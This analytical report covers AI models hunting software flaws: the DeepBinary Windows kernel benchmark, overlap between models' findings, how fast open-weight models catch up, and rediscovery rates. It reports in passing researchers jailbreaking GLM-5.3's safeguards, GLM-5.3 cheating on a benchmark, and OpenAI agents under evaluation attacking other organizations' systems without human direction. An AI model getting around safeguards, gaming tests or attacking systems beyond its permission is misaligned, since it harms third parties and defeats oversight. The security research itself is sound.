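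The most thorough open-ended search so far is DeepBinary, described in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026). Seven models searched twelve components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, in the December 2025 version of Windows. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models worked from the compiled program, with one tool that translates machine code into a more readable form and another for watching the kernel as it runs.

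Each search covered one component. The model was told to find every distinct crash in it, with no hints about where to look or what kind of flaw to look for. It worked on isolated machines until it had written three million tokens (word fragments), which took about a day on average. For each flaw, it had to explain the cause and supply a program that crashed Windows.

An automated judge reran each program on fresh machines. GPT-6 Sol, which was also one of the seven models, then decided whether the explanation fitted the crash and whether two reports described the same flaw. Two reports counted as the same flaw if one minimal repair would stop both crashes. People reviewed the 334 verdicts and changed ten.

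The models submitted 334 reports, of which 58 were invalid and 28 repeated something the same model had already reported. That left 248 findings:

| Model | Developer | Findings | Still worked in September 2026 | Cost of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 116 | 46 | $4,318 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 56 | 23 | $9,788 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 25 | 11 | $4,120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 19 | 13 | $208 |
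| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 15 | 11 | $2,478 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 13 | 5 | $5,020 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 4 | 1 | $92 |
| All | | 248 | 110 | about $26,000 |

Three components that read disk images accounted for 75% of the findings, and every model found at least half of its flaws there. The models' findings therefore clustered in the same places, much as human bug hunters' findings do.

### Counting flaws and counting findings

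Kim and colleagues measured the overlap between models using the 110 findings that still crashed an up-to-date version of Windows nine months later. These findings covered 70 distinct flaws. Of these, 16 were found by more than one model, and the other 54 were each found by only one.

More than one model found 16 of the 70 flaws (23%). But 56 of the 110 findings (51%) were of flaws that at least one other model also found, because an average of 3.5 models found each of those 16 flaws.

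Of the flaws on the combined list, 23% were found by more than one model. For a developer whose model has just found a flaw, the more relevant figure is the chance that another model has found it too, which was 51% for an average finding in this experiment. The first calculation counts a flaw with five finders once. The second counts it five times, because five parties would each be wrong to think that they alone knew about it.

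The 51% is an average over strong and weak models, and the strongest model's findings overlapped less with the others'. Only 16 flaws had more than one finder, so at most 16 of GPT-6 Sol's 46 surviving findings (35%) were also found by another model. The other six models must then account for at least 40 of the 56 shared findings, so at least 63% of their 64 findings were shared. A leading model's findings are more likely to be exclusive than its rivals', at least when each rival searches only once.

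These figures leave out the 138 findings that no longer worked. Flaws that were easy for several models to find may also have been easy for Microsoft or its informants to find, so the overlap among all 248 findings may have been higher. The figures could also overstate the overlap if the judge merged different flaws that cause similar crashes. The judge recognized every duplicate in a test of 48 reports, but Kim and colleagues did not test for this error.

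Only ten of the 110 surviving findings were in the two most severe classes. Those ten covered nine distinct flaws, so there was almost no overlap, but ten findings are too few to say whether models overlap less on severe flaws.

### Echo's three models

*Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), a press release from the security company Echo published by IT Business Net, reports a smaller comparison that found even less overlap. Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three popular open-source projects. Of the 121 distinct potential issues left after filtering, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two and 1 by all three.

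The first method counts issues, and more than one model found 21 of the 121 (17%). The second counts findings, and 43 of the models' 143 findings (30%) were of issues that another model also found.

| | Models | Distinct flaws or issues | Found by more than one model | Findings | Also found by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepBinary | 7 | 70 | 16 (23%) | 110 | 56 (51%) |
| Echo | 3 | 121 | 21 (17%) | 143 | 43 (30%) |

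Some of the difference arises because only two other models could match a given finding in Echo's test, compared with six in DeepBinary.

Echo's issues are also less certain to be real. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo sent 55 issues rated high or critical for testing with working attacks and confirmed 31 as highly severe. Of the other 24, 13 did not work at all and 11 did less damage than the model had predicted (Smith, 2026, *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*). GLM-5.3, one of the three competitors, wrote the attacks for all 55. The remaining 66 issues, which the models had rated less severe, did not go through this test.

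False alarms can distort the overlap in either direction. They lower it if each model reports different ones, but models also make the same mistakes, which raises it. All three models had flagged eight issues in common before filtering, and only one of the eight remained afterward.

Echo's product runs several models together, so the company benefits if customers believe that one model isn't enough. Its numbers are still plausible given DeepBinary's, but each model ran only once on each project, and variation between runs can by itself produce different lists.

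### Running the same model again

Suppose two models are equally able to find the same 40 flaws, but a single run of either finds a random half of them. One run of each model will find 20 flaws, and on average only 10 will be found by both. Half of each model's findings would be missing from the other's, which would look like a difference in ability even though there is none.

Half is a realistic figure for the share of flaws that one run finds. Cloudflare says that a single run of its own AI bug-hunting procedure finds only about half the flaws that several runs would, and that those it finds tend to be the simpler ones.

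On HoF-Bench, four passes by the best model found 65 flaws, while single passes by each of the four best models together found an average of 68. Simecek and colleagues conclude that using different models finds more flaws than rerunning the best one. The result supports this, since the mix did better even though three of its four models were weaker. But the gain was only three flaws out of 95, so much of what looks like a difference between models is probably luck.

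Kim and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Sol on all twelve components eleven times, with a smaller budget of two million tokens per component. Together, these runs found 125 distinct flaws that still worked in September, compared with 46 in the model's single longer run. The eleven runs used five different sets of tools, which may account for some of the gain.

The two experiments together produced 146 distinct surviving flaws. The repeated runs of Sol contributed 76 that no model had found in the main comparison, and 58 of those appeared in only one run. But 21 of the 70 flaws from the main comparison appeared in none of the eleven runs, so repetition didn't fully replace the longer search and the other models.

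Searching for longer also helped, at least for the strongest model. Sol found 51 flaws in the first third of its three-million-token budget, 22 in the second and 43 in the last, so it was far from finished. Grok found 18, then 6, then 1. An overlap measured after one day reflects only what rivals find in that time, and a determined rival can search for longer.

### Reading faulty code without reporting it

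The models often opened a function that contained a flaw without reporting the flaw. For 77 of the 110 surviving findings in DeepBinary, at least one other model had opened the same function by the same point in its own search but never reported a flaw there. In one case, all six of the other models opened the faulty function early and reported nothing, while GLM 5.3 reported the flaw after writing about 600,000 tokens.

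The experiment's 248 findings involved 154 faulty functions. According to the logs, each model opened between 47% and 89% of these functions. Claude Opus 5 opened 90 and correctly reported flaws in 52, while GLM 5.3 opened 113 and reported flaws in 13. The number of functions a model opened in a search had almost no correlation with the number of flaws it found.

Opening a function is weak evidence that a model read it carefully, since a model may open hundreds of functions and analyze only a few closely. Smith describes a similar case from Echo's study, in which only Mythos reported the flaw. GLM-5.3 had not read the relevant code, and GPT-5.6 Sol had read it while looking for another type of attack.

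In most cases, a rival that missed a flaw had already opened the right code, so a somewhat better model, or another run of the same one, might find it. That makes low overlap less reassuring for anyone hoping to keep a flaw exclusive. The flaws might have stayed hidden longer if rivals had never looked in the right places, because somebody would first have had to change the search.

### Comparison with Microsoft's own fixes

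Kim and colleagues had a second way to check for rediscovery. They compared successive versions of the Windows components they were studying and identified 228 fixes that Microsoft made between January and September 2026 for flaws present in the December version. Those flaws had been found independently of the experiment, whether by Microsoft's staff, outside researchers or other AI systems.

Seven models each spent about a day on each component. Together, their findings matched only 58 (25%) of the 228 fixes Microsoft had made for flaws that other people had found.

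Many of the models' findings were not exclusive, though. Of the 248, 138 (56%) no longer worked on the September version. This percentage also depends on whether one counts findings or flaws, because several findings often matched a single fix. If each of the 58 matching fixes counts as one flaw, then adding the 70 flaws that survived gives about 128 distinct flaws, of which fixes had eliminated roughly 45%.

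Survival depended strongly on severity:

| What an attacker could do | Findings | Still worked after nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Take control through network traffic or a disk image | 38 | 6 (16%) |
| Gain higher privileges on the machine | 26 | 4 (15%) |
| Read protected memory | 114 | 50 (44%) |
| Only crash the machine | 70 | 50 (71%) |

Only 10 of the 64 findings in the two most severe classes still worked. Kim and colleagues checked whether Microsoft had repaired the flaws behind the other 54 or an update had accidentally blocked the attacks somewhere else. Microsoft had repaired the flaw the model reported in 48 of those cases, so it had fixed three-quarters of the 64 within nine months.

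That is much higher than the 13% to 21% of new flaws that became public within a year in RAND's data, but the figures are not directly comparable. RAND's collection included many obscure products, whereas many people search for flaws in Windows. RAND also followed each flaw forward from its discovery, while the models in DeepBinary searched an old version of Windows when many of the fixes already existed.

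Rediscovery may not explain all of the difference between the classes either. Microsoft has more reason to fix a flaw that gives an attacker control than one that only crashes the machine, so it may know about some of the remaining crash flaws and not have fixed them.

Memory is another possible explanation, since a model that had read about a fix in training could report the flaw without searching for it. Kim and colleagues compared dates and found that at most 27 of the 248 findings (11%) matched a fix that was public early enough for the model to have learned of it. Microsoft released 171 of the 228 fixes in July or later, after the training cutoff of every model with a published cutoff. Those models were about as likely to find flaws fixed after their cutoff as before it, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

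### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

The overlap between two searches also gives a rough idea of how many flaws a program contains. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and see how many have marks. If the first search finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂ and they have m in common, the estimated total is

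N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

Suppose one model finds 40 flaws in a program, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first model found 12 of the second model's 30, or 40%. If the second list is a fair sample of all the flaws, the first model also found about 40% of the total, so the total is about 40 / 0.4 = 100. Between them the two models have found 58, which leaves about 42 that neither has found.

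The method assumes that a flaw found in one search is no more likely to turn up in the other. Real searches break this assumption because some flaws are easier to find than others. For example, a program might have 50 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, and two models might each find 80% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones. Each would find 50 flaws, 40 easy and 10 hard. They would have about 32 easy flaws and 1 hard one in common, so the method would estimate a total of 50 × 50 / 33, or about 76, when the true total is 150. The overlap in easy flaws makes it look as if the models have found most of the flaws, even though most of the hard ones remain.

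Models with similar training or the same tools will find even more of the same flaws, which lowers the estimate further. Simecek and colleagues found that repeated passes by one model agreed more often than chance would predict, even after they accounted for the model's strength and each flaw's difficulty. Two runs of the same model are therefore a poor basis for an estimate. If one model concentrates on networking code and another on disk images, they will find few of the same flaws and the estimate will be too high.

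If the 228 fixes in DeepBinary count as one search and the models' roughly 128 flaws as the other, the formula gives 228 × 128 / 58, or about 500 flaws in the twelve components. This estimate is very rough. Both searches probably favored severe flaws, which would make it too low, but it would be too high if Microsoft tends to leave simple crashes unfixed. A total of several hundred is still plausible, because the 228 fixes and the 146 surviving flaws already add up to 374. With that many flaws, two capable models can both do well and still find mostly different ones.

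## How soon other developers match the leading model

How long a restricted model keeps defenders ahead depends partly on the catch-up lag, the time rivals need to gain the same ability. For models that find and exploit software flaws, published estimates of this lag range from about four months to almost fourteen. They vary mostly because researchers have measured different intervals.

Most of the estimates concern open-weight models, which give attackers the most freedom. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own computers, so it can block requests and ban users. A developer can do neither once people have downloaded a model's weights.

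### Three ways to measure the lag

The most common way to estimate the lag is to compare scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. If the best closed models gain three points a month on a benchmark and the best open-weight model is 24 points behind them, the lag is 24 / 3 = 8 months. Researchers can average this estimate over many models and benchmarks so that the result doesn't depend on a single release.

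Benchmarks can make the lag look too short. Once the leading models are close to the maximum score, they have little room to show further progress, and the followers seem to catch up. Kim and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped CyberGym, a widely used security benchmark, for this reason. Models can also raise their scores by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks, found this in some of GLM-5.3's correct answers. But testers who make little effort to get the best out of an open-weight model will overstate its lag.

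Another method is to find two models that seem equally able and count the months between their releases. This is easy to understand, but two models can be equal at one task and far apart at another. The count also understates the leading developer's own lead, because the developer had its model before releasing it.

The last method measures the lag by documented success on real software, such as flaws that the software's maker has confirmed, instead of by scores. Defenders care about this ability, but the method usually overstates the lag because a capable model may be available for months before anyone tries it on a real program, gets the findings confirmed and publishes them.

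### Estimates from benchmarks

Lbath and colleagues compared closed and open-weight models using scores since 2024 on twelve security benchmarks. They kept only the models that had set a new record in their group, then fitted a trend to each group, allowing for differences between benchmarks. The open-weight trend was about 8 months behind the closed trend, with a range of 5.4 to 10.0 months.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a shorter lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. One gives each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model five months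 older.

In the other kind of test, models attack a simulated company network. The main test requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

That range understates DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best model of its time, so V4 Pro's lag there must have been longer than seven months. AISI gives the network tests less weight because it has few of them. They also measure a lot besides finding flaws, such as keeping to a plan over a long attack.

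The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models of February 2026. CAISI rated its overall ability as level with a model from December 2025. The lag may therefore be shorter in security skills than in overall ability.

In October, the research organization Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on Epoch's index of cyber ability (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

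| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | Record scores on twelve benchmarks since 2024 | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 with the past scores of closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, cited by Lbath and colleagues | GLM-5.3 with the best US models | About 4 months |
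| Lbath and colleagues | First documented discovery on real software | About 10 to 14 months |

The eight-month estimate covers a period of nearly three years. If the lag has been shrinking, as AISI found, 4 to 7 months is a better estimate for 2026.

### Estimates from real software

For their real-software estimates, Lbath and colleagues counted time from when any AI system first found flaws in a given program without human help. They called a system "capable" if most of its reports were correct, and "expert" if its reports were correct about as often as an expert's, or roughly nine times in ten.

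A commercial agent reached the capable standard around June 2025. The first system with an open-weight model reached it 9.9 months later, in April 2026, when Chrome's developers confirmed flaws that an agent using Kimi K2.5 had reported. For the expert standard, the lag was 13.7 months, from August 2025 to October 2026, when 94.5% of the reports from a system using DeepSeek V4 Pro proved true.

Lbath and colleagues call these figures upper bounds, and the DeepSeek case shows why. AISI's comparison implies that V4 Pro came out around April 2026, six months before the result. If the model could already do the same work at release, the lag was about eight months, and the other six months were the time it took somebody to try it and publish.

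The figures also depend heavily on single sources. Removing the earliest source at either end could change the 9.9-month figure for discovery to anywhere from 7.8 to 15.9 months. Closed systems available to any customer caught up faster, with lags of 5.0 months at the capable standard and 8.9 months at the expert standard.

Nobody has yet matched the highest standard in the comparison, which is expert accuracy on code that specialists and automated tools had already examined for years. Claude Mythos Preview reached it in May 2026, when independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings. By 7 November, about six months later, Lbath and colleagues had found no comparable result from a publicly available system, open-weight or closed. An average of completed catch-ups omits this unfinished lag, just as an average over published flaws would omit those in RAND's collection that were still secret.

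### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

In the best-documented case of catching up, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) dates Anthropic's announcement to 7 April 2026. Z.ai followed on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so the lag to the planned download date was nearly five months.

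Mythos Preview had seemed far ahead of other models. In May, Anthropic reported results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview completed attacks on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model had completed any, and it completed two with the help of proprietary software.

By September, Anthropic's own researchers thought comparable models had arrived. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe GLM-5.3 as strong at building complete attacks without human help. They used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Lbath and colleagues report that, on a benchmark of flaws in browser engines, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 14%.

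If both models had 410 independent attempts, the margin of error on that two-point difference is between four and five points, so the models may be equally good, or GLM-5.3 may be noticeably worse. Anthropic was also testing a competitor's product, but CAISI's estimate of about four months supports Anthropic's conclusion.

Epoch's estimate does not. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so on Epoch's index GLM-5.3 had yet to catch up with it. The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3 and for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview:

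| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in a six-hour test | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 showed no lag on CyberGym, but Anthropic had dropped that benchmark as too easy. CyberGym also isn't really a test of discovery, although Z.ai describes it as one. Kim and colleagues class it with tests that point the model to an already disclosed flaw. GLM-5.3 was well behind on the two tests of building attacks.

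A single developer can shorten the lag for everybody. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model in July, scored 32% on ExploitBench in tests by CAISI and AISI, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. Weeks later, Z.ai announced a model with a score of 54.4%.

It is less clear how far ahead Mythos Preview ever was at finding flaws. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at about the same time as Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI noted in June that some people considered the two models equal on a range of cyber benchmarks. According to a jc-aiwiki summary of Epoch's analysis, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, but its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain because spending on searches had risen at the same time.

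### Why a short lag can leave a wide gap

In DeepBinary's search of Windows components, the open-weight models found far fewer flaws than the best closed models, which seems hard to reconcile with a lag of a few months.

Part of the answer is that DeepBinary compared GLM-5.3 with newer models than Mythos Preview. When progress is fast, a model that is a few months behind can be much weaker than the current leader. AISI measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete reliably, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a model that is *L* months behind has this share of the leader's horizon:

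share = 2^(−L/d)

With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks about 55% as long, and a model eight months behind only 31% as long. With AISI's earlier estimate of an eight-month doubling time, the second model could handle tasks 50% as long. The same lag in months therefore means a wider gap in ability when progress is faster.

However, time horizons do not measure how many flaws a model finds, and GLM-5.3 found only 11% as many as GPT-6 Sol. Long searches through compiled code probably also require abilities that most benchmarks do not test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest reported score of the seven models on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, but found only 19 flaws. Benchmarks may therefore understate how far behind open-weight models are when nobody tells them where to look. DeepBinary cannot show how many months behind they are, because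 Kim and colleagues did not run the closed models of early 2026.

The gap was also mainly between two closed models and all the others. Grok 4.7, which is also closed, found only six more flaws than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Kim and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's findings would have earned more in bounties, $68,000 compared with $57,500 for Grok's.

### What shortens the lag

Better software can make up for a weaker model. Lbath and colleagues found that by October 2025, months before Mythos Preview, AI agents were finding, confirming and patching flaws in real software without human help. AISLE, a vendor, claimed in June 2026 that its system outperformed Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). DeepBinary confirms that tools matter, as GPT-6 Sol reported 67% fewer flaws without the tool that makes compiled code readable.

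A rival does not always need to train a new model from scratch. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the training that follows the expensive first stage. Z.ai says this more than doubled the model's scores on exploitation benchmarks, and it announced the result only two months after releasing GLM-5.2.

Low prices let a rival make up for a lower success rate with more attempts. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as comparable US models. AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so 44 DeepSeek attempts cost about as much as one Opus attempt.

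If each attempt has a probability *p* of finding a particular flaw, the chance of finding it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt would have about a 90% chance of finding it within 44 attempts. The actual figure would be lower because one model's attempts tend to fail in the same places. Extra attempts don't help with flaws the model cannot recognize at all.

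Rivals can also learn from the leader through distillation, training one model on another's answers. The White House argued in an April 2026 memorandum that models made by covert distillation appear comparable to the original on select benchmarks but lack its full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, and cited GLM-5.1's security skills as a counterexample. Distillation requires many answers from the leading model, so it should be harder when few people can use that model.

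Anyone who stole the leading model's weights could match it immediately, given the hardware to run them. The published estimates of the lag can't account for theft, because they rely on models and results that developers have made public.

### What lengthens it

Limited computing power is the usual explanation for Chinese developers' lag. Pukar Hamal, head of SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data needed to build a competitive leading model. GLM-5.3 weakens that argument, at least for security skills, since it came out less than two months later. But chips still limit how many searches a rival can run, so one with few chips may have a capable model but little ability to use it widely.

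A rival must also separate real flaws from false alarms. Only about 5% of the reports sent in 2025 to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were valid, according to figures collected by Lbath and colleagues. An attacker working through such a list would waste most of their effort. Good software around the model now makes the sorting easier for anyone who has it, as the DeepSeek system's 94.5% accuracy shows.

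The leading developers are further ahead than the estimates suggest because they also have unreleased models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked other organizations' systems without human direction, finding and exploiting unknown flaws over days to weeks. Lbath and colleagues rate these attacks above anything documented for a model available outside the laboratories by early November.

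But rivals can have unreleased models too. A government that had built or stolen a capable model for spying would have little reason to announce it. Defenders who rely on the public estimates could then think they were months ahead of an attacker who had already caught up.

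## Estimating how long a discovered flaw stays exclusive

The usual measure of how fast rivals find particular flaws once they have caught up is a hazard rate, λ. This is the chance per unit of time that somebody else finds a flaw, given that nobody else has found it yet. The catch-up lag does not determine this rate.

If λ never changes, the share of flaws still exclusive after a time *t* is

e^(−λt)

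With λ = 0.12 a year, rivals find about 1% of the remaining exclusive flaws each month. Someone who starts with 1,000 loses about ten in the first month, and about five a month once 500 are left. The average flaw stays exclusive for 1/λ, or a little over eight years, and rivals have found half of them after 0.69/λ, or just under six years.

### Testing a constant rate

RAND's best-known figure, a loss of about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year, corresponds to a constant rate of λ = 0.059 per year. At that rate, the loss would be 1.4% in 90 days and 56% in 14 years. RAND's figures for those periods are 0.87% and 40%, so a constant rate seems to overestimate the loss over both periods.

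Allowing rediscovery rates to vary between flaws seems to solve the long-run problem. Suppose half the flaws have λ = 0.125 per year and nobody ever rediscovers the other half. The loss would then be 5.9% after one year and 41% after 14 years, both close to RAND's figures.

But that agreement is meaningless, because RAND's percentages do not follow one group of flaws over time. The 5.7% and the 0.87% are medians. When Ablon and Bogart used 30-day periods, the median was zero because nothing became public in at least half of them, even though λ is above zero. The 40% combines old and recent finds. The mixture also predicts that outsiders would find only 23% of flaws within five years, whereas RAND estimates that half become public in that time.

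A proper test has to follow each flaw from the day BUSBY found it, as RAND's survival analysis does. That analysis estimates a constant rate of 0.145 a year (95% confidence interval 0.113 to 0.186), more than twice the rate implied by the 5.7% figure. The average life of 6.9 years is the inverse of this rate (1 / 0.145).

| Years since discovery | Still secret, RAND's data | One constant rate (0.145) | Two groups of flaws |
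|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 87% | 79% |
| 2 | 71% | 75% | 70% |
| 3 | 63% | 65% | 62% |
| 5 | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 7 | 42% | 36% | 39% |

A constant rate fits the data fairly well after the second year but misses many of the early losses. If the risk had been the same at every age, about 16 of the 63 recorded losses would have come in a flaw's first year. Instead, 26 did, and chance alone would produce an excess that large less than 1% of the time. Ablon and Bogart considered the rate roughly constant because their estimates at each age were so uncertain, but they acknowledge that their fitted curves tend to overestimate survival in the first two years.

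The last column assumes two groups of flaws. Outsiders find 12% of the flaws quickly, at a rate of 4 a year for each flaw, and the other 88% slowly, at 0.115 a year. These rates are not probabilities, so they can be higher than 1, and a rate of 4 a year means an average wait of three months. The average rate across the flaws they haven't yet found starts at about 0.58 a year and falls to about 0.13 after one year. It falls because almost all the remaining flaws are hard to find, not because any individual flaw has become safer.

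RAND's yearly data can't show how big the quick group is. A group of 20% with a rate of 1 a year, alongside 80% with a rate of 0.09, fits about as well. The choice matters most for short periods such as an embargo:

| Model | Lost in the first 90 days |
|---|---|
| Constant rate from the 5.7% figure | 1.4% |
| Constant rate from RAND's survival analysis | 3.5% |
| 20% of flaws at 1 a year, the rest at 0.09 | 6% |
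| 12% of flaws at 4 a year, the rest at 0.115 | 10% |

Browser data also suggest that rediscovery is most likely soon after the first report, even after accounting for fixes. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* calculates the share of still-unfixed flaws that received a second report on each day after the first. This daily chance fell roughly in proportion to *t*^(−0.70) in Chromium and *t*^(−0.61) in Firefox, where *t* is the number of days since the first report. According to these curves, an unfixed flaw's chance of being rediscovered on day 30 is about one-eleventh of its chance on day 1 in Chromium, and about one-eighth in Firefox.

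Atefi and colleagues conclude that only a limited pool of flaws is quick and easy to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time. Their data could also be explained by many people examining the same code at once, for instance just after a release, and then moving on. In that case the rediscovery rate falls because people have stopped searching, and it could rise again if they resumed. A flaw's survival for a year is therefore good evidence that it is hard to find only if people kept searching the code.

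### What determines the rate

For a single flaw, the hazard rate is roughly

λ = capable searchers × searches each makes per year × chance that one search finds the flaw

Suppose 20 groups each search a program three times a year, and each search has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw. Then λ = 20 × 3 × 0.02 = 1.2 a year, and the flaw has a 30% chance of staying exclusive for a year. If the number of groups doubles, that chance falls to 9%.

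Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied nearly 300 open-source programs with two widely used fuzzers. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same known flaws in half the time. But the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of new flaws it finds in a fixed time.

The reason is that some flaws are far harder to find than others. If one input in a thousand triggers the first flaw, one in two thousand the second, and one in four thousand the third, then testing twice as many inputs puts roughly one more flaw within reach. In Böhme and Falk's tests, a fuzzer on one machine found one flaw within 20 seconds in all twenty runs, but never found either of two others in six hours.

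The halving of search time is partly an assumption. Böhme and Falk estimated how fuzzers would perform on hundreds of machines by dividing the times recorded in ordinary runs by the number of machines, which assumes that the machines would share their progress perfectly. The exponential growth in computing power needed to find new flaws has better support, because the records themselves show discoveries becoming rarer as a run goes on.

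If everyone doubles their searching, each party finds only a few more flaws, but the expected time before a rival finds any given flaw is halved.

It is better news for a defender who searches first and fixes what turns up. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google uses a hundred times its usual number of machines, finds five new critical flaws and fixes them. They estimate that an attacker with twice that many machines would then have about a 15% chance or less of finding another critical flaw. That seems too low. If a hundredfold increase yields five flaws, a further doubling should yield about 0.75 on average, or roughly an even chance of finding at least one. Even so, the attacker would find little for such a large search.

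AI models may not follow the same law as fuzzers. GPT-6 Sol found nearly twice as many flaws in the last third of its DeepBinary search as in the second, whereas a fuzzer's rate of discovery would have kept falling. A better model can also make a hard flaw much easier to find, which adding machines to an old fuzzer cannot do.

### Overlap between searches

Multiplying one searcher's rediscovery rate by the number of searchers assumes that they find flaws independently. Rivals with the same model and tools tend to miss the same flaws, so ten of them may find few more than one would.

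Suppose a search finds 1% of a set of flaws on average. Every flaw might have a 1% chance of turning up in each search, or a tenth of the flaws might have a 10% chance and the rest none.

| Number of searches | Found if every flaw has a 1% chance | Found if a tenth have a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |

A single search finds about the same share of flaws in both cases. After a hundred searches, rivals have found most of the flaws in the first case, but in the second they have found nearly all of the easy tenth and none of the rest.

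AI searches probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Simecek and colleagues found that when a model detected a flaw in any of its four passes, it detected it in all four only 38% of the time. In the other 62% of cases, repeating the search could find a flaw that an earlier pass had missed.

The rate also depends on how closely a rival's search resembles the one that first found the flaw. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compares two runs of each of several models on the same benchmark. Of the flaws found in at least one run, 35% to 83% were found in both. If both runs found the same number of flaws, 52% to 91% of the flaws from one run also turned up in the other.

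A rival who obtains the model that found a flaw and runs it on the same program may therefore have a better than even chance of finding the flaw in a single search. At those odds, exclusivity may end the first time a rival searches. In April 2026, a participant in a mailing-list discussion archived by Openwall reported that several independent groups using language models had been finding the same flaws during the embargo.

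The amount of searching isn't fixed either, because searchers go where they expect to find flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied what happened when large US firms got early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Outside researchers who had previously worked only on those firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They were just as likely as before to be active in a given month.

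So if one company searches its own code thoroughly, flaws in other companies' code may become less exclusive. Mosk's result concerns bounty hunters, who earn nothing for a flaw that the company has already found. Attackers may respond similarly, since they can no longer use a flaw once the company fixes it. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model such a response for attacks on AI systems. The attacker decides how much to search after the defender has invested in finding and repairing weaknesses, and enough investment can make searching unprofitable for the attacker.

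### The jump when rivals catch up

Once rivals have a comparable model, the chance that any one of their searches finds a particular flaw may rise sharply. The simplest way to represent this is with one rate, λ₀, until the catch-up lag *L* has passed, and a higher one, λ₁, from then on. The share still exclusive at a later time *t* is

e^(−λ₀L − λ₁(t − L))

No study has measured λ₁ directly. The nearest substitute comes from DeepBinary, where 138 of the models' 248 findings in a December 2025 version of Windows no longer worked nine months later. If rivals had found those flaws at a constant rate, it would have been

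λ = −ln(110/248) / 0.75 ≈ 1.1 a year

For the two most severe classes, in which only 10 of 64 findings still worked, the rate would have been about 2.5 a year.

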